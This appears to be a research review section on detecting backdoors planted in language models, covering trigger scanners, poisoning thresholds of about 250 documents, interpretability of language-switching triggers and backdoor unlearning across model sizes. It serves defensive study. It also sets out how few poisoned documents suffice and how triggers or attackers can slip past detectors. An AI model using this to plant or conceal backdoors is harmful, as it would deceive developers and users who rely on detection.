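Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger in text the model has memorised. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. As of late 2026, the 14-billion-parameter model appears to be the largest in a published evaluation of trigger recovery, but the largest openly available models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, but this result doesn't show how model size affects detection, because the models came from families that also differ in vocabulary, design and training data. A family whose backdoor responds to a single vertical bar is easier to scan than one whose backdoor needs the full trigger, whatever the size of the models. A controlled test would compare models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same poisoned examples, and would report separately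 how often the model reveals the trigger and how often the scanner recognises it.

BAIT, which reconstructs the attacker's target text instead of the trigger, has a similar gap, because its published timing comparison covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Shen, Cheng and colleagues also scanned closed OpenAI models, but OpenAI does not disclose their sizes.

### How many poisoned documents a larger model needs

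In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs about as many poisoned documents to backdoor a small model as a large one. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a trigger that made them write gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents did not work reliably.

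Apertus, an open model family, is a case outside the laboratory that fits this result. Its developers put 50 conversations with a language-switching trigger into the training text and repeated them twice. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Forensics* that the trigger did not work reliably in the released models, and they suspect there were too few examples.

If the number of poisoned documents stays constant, their share of the training text shrinks as the model grows. The next table shows how this could affect the two language-model detectors, assuming 250 poisoned documents with 420,000 tokens in total and 20 training tokens per parameter. The fourth column gives the average number of unprompted texts the model would have to generate to produce one poisoned text, if it produced texts in the same proportions as its training data. The last column gives BAIT's approximate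 lower limit for the model's certainty about the final target token, calculated from the poisoned share and the other values in the earlier Llama 3 example.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Texts per poisoned text | BAIT's lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 | 0.75 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 620,000 | 0.39 |
| 70 billion (extrapolated) | 1.4 trillion | 0.00003% | 3.3 million | 0.12 |

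BAIT's lower limit stays close to the earlier 0.78 until so little of the data is poisoned that the target text is nearly as likely to come from clean data by chance. At a lower limit of 0.12, the theory gives little assurance that BAIT will find the backdoor, although the model could be more than 12 per cent certain. The formula covers only fixed target texts, so it would not apply to the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

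The numbers for Microsoft's scanner are also rough, because models repeat some texts far more often than their share of the training data would suggest, especially texts that occur many times or come late in training. The scanner's tests on fixed-output backdoors were much easier, with half of the training examples poisoned. An attacker who fine-tunes a finished model can poison a large share of the training examples at any model size. The shrinking share of poisoned data matters most when an attacker can only slip documents into someone else's pretraining data.

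A rare text can still be useful if a detector recognises it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a score, based on the model's internal activations, that ranked the only Harry Potter text second among 512 unprompted outputs. The first and third were a number and a piece of arithmetic, essentially noise. Such a score would leave an inspector less to read, but the model first has to produce a relevant text.

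A trigger can strongly affect a model even when poisoned examples make up a small share of its training data. Souly and colleagues' attack worked about as well in large models as in small ones. A method that tests triggers directly would therefore detect a similarly strong change in behaviour at every size, provided it tried the right trigger.

### Triggers planted during pretraining

The French research institute Inria built Gaperon, a family of French and English language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, and planted harmless triggers in them during pretraining. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. Researchers can therefore study a realistic kind of backdoor at three sizes within one family.

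In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether triggers use different attention heads from ordinary language. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. They ran the model on 1,000 English passages followed by a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They identified the heads that handle ordinary language in the same way, using English passages and translated ones, and compared the ten most important heads in each case.

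They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes and two languages, so the two sets of ten shared three to six heads. Random sets would average below 0.01. The backdoor therefore works partly through components that the model already uses to choose a language, and a detector that looks for an isolated, abnormal component could miss it at any of these sizes.

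The overlap between the heads for the French trigger and those for the German trigger did increase with model size, from 0.18 at 1 billion parameters to 0.33 at 8 billion and 0.43 at 24 billion. These scores correspond to three, five and six shared heads out of ten. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that larger models handle different triggers with more of the same components. With one model per size, a difference of three heads is weak evidence for a trend. If the trend is real, it might help defenders, because a component found with one known trigger could help them find another trigger.

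The signal can be hard to see between the point where the model recognises the trigger and the point where it changes language. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell French from English using the activations of each layer of the 8-billion-parameter model. In most of the middle and late layers, these classifiers labelled a triggered English text as English, although the model was about to continue in French. Disrupting the activations at the trigger's last token still stopped the switch, so the signal was present in these layers. Only the last layer converted it into a form that the classifiers recognised as French.

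Kulumba and colleagues also found that the trigger still worked when its three words were rearranged. It succeeded 98.9 per cent of the time in the original order, at least 96 per cent in four other orders, and 69.8 per cent when the words were reversed. A search could therefore recover all three words but be unable to determine their original order from the model's behaviour. This is a much milder failure than in the 2023 competition, where the recovered strings had almost nothing in common with the planted ones.

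#### Features that detect a trigger but do not control it

Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the models' activations down into features, then looked for features that responded to the trigger but not to ordinary text or requests for translation. They scored each feature with F1, which is 1 if the feature responds to every triggered prompt and to nothing else. Then they turned features off to see whether the models stopped switching languages, and turned them on in untriggered prompts to see whether the models started.

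Many features that detected the trigger had little influence on what the model did. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the attention output had a perfect F1 score. Switching it on produced French only 1 per cent of the time, and switching off the features selected in the same run did not reduce the triggered behaviour. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, had much more influence. Switching a set of them off reduced French continuations of triggered prompts from 82 to 3 per cent, and switching one on produced French in 89 per cent of untriggered prompts.

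This matters for methods that search for a trigger by working backwards from the model's internal features, because a feature can reliably detect a trigger already in the prompt without being a useful starting point for a search. Antoun and colleagues could remove the German trigger's effect almost completely, but in their layer-by-layer tests, switching features on produced German no more than 1 per cent of the time. They attribute this to the small amount of German in the training data.

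The results across model sizes are mixed. In the 1-billion-parameter model, no feature detected both triggers well. In the 8-billion-parameter model, some features did so in 13 of the 27 layers that qualified for comparison, and good detectors appeared over a wider range of layers. In this respect, the larger model was easier to analyse. At 24 billion parameters, however, the sparse autoencoders did not train reliably, and the computation required limited further attempts. This is an obstacle for the method, but it is little evidence that the backdoor itself is harder to detect, since a better autoencoder might reveal it just as easily.

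In all three studies, the researchers knew the triggers in advance. They needed prompts with the real trigger to decide which heads or features to examine, so none of the studies shows that an inspector could find an unknown trigger. Antoun and colleagues came closest when they trained autoencoders on text with the triggers removed. The autoencoders still learnt features that separated triggered prompts from others, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But the researchers chose those features by testing them on triggered prompts, which an inspector who didn't know the trigger could not do.

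#### Working without the trigger

A defender may be able to act without recovering the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple activation classifiers that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with AUCs above 0.99. Some were built from general contrasts that did not include the trigger. The classifiers detect an attack only once somebody has used the trigger, and the paper warns that an attacker could train a model to evade a known classifier.

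Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tried to remove backdoors rather than detect them. They planted backdoors in six models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then trained each model to ignore one known trigger. This often suppressed other backdoors too. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German trigger also disabled the French one. In principle, defenders could plant and then remove their own backdoor in the hope of removing an attacker's too.

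Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", mostly remained after other kinds were removed. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner detect this kind best, so removal and detection might complement each other. But removal carries over only if the attacker's backdoor resembles the defender's closely enough, and the defender cannot check this directly without the attacker's trigger.

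### Is detection infeasible for large language models?

Reese and colleagues judge in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that traditional detection is computationally infeasible for large language models. BAIT had an AUC of 1.00 in the programme's language-model round, but the models in that round had fixed target texts, whereas Reese and colleagues worry about abstract triggers, such as a topic, and triggers that depend on the course of a conversation.

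The perfect score comes from only 12 models, which give at most 36 pairs of a backdoored and a clean model to compare. It shows that detection can work at 7 billion parameters under favourable conditions, but results from a single size cannot show how accuracy changes as models grow.

The claim that detection is infeasible is too broad when the target text is fixed. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has the same vocabulary as the 7-billion one, so BAIT would need about the same number of predictions. If each took ten times as long, the 290-second scan would last about 48 minutes, which is still practical. This estimate doesn't account for the larger model's extra memory needs or any change in accuracy.

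A complicated trigger doesn't necessarily defeat BAIT either. The final report describes tests with a composite attack, which requires one phrase in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and another in the user's message. The attacker also trains the model not to react to either phrase alone. A search for the trigger would have to find both phrases and put them in the right places, while BAIT only needs to find the text that the phrases produce. It might therefore also find a fixed text produced by an abstract trigger, although that round did not test this.

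Reese and colleagues' concern is much stronger when neither the trigger nor the output has a fixed wording. Suppose a model gives subtly worse advice whenever a conversation suggests that the user works for a particular government. BAIT has no target text to reconstruct, and Microsoft's scanner has no repeated string to extract. An inspector would have to try many conversations and judge whether the answers were worse than they should be. This is difficult with a small model too, but each trial takes more compute with a larger one. A larger model may also recognise subtler cues, which would give the attacker more triggers to choose from.
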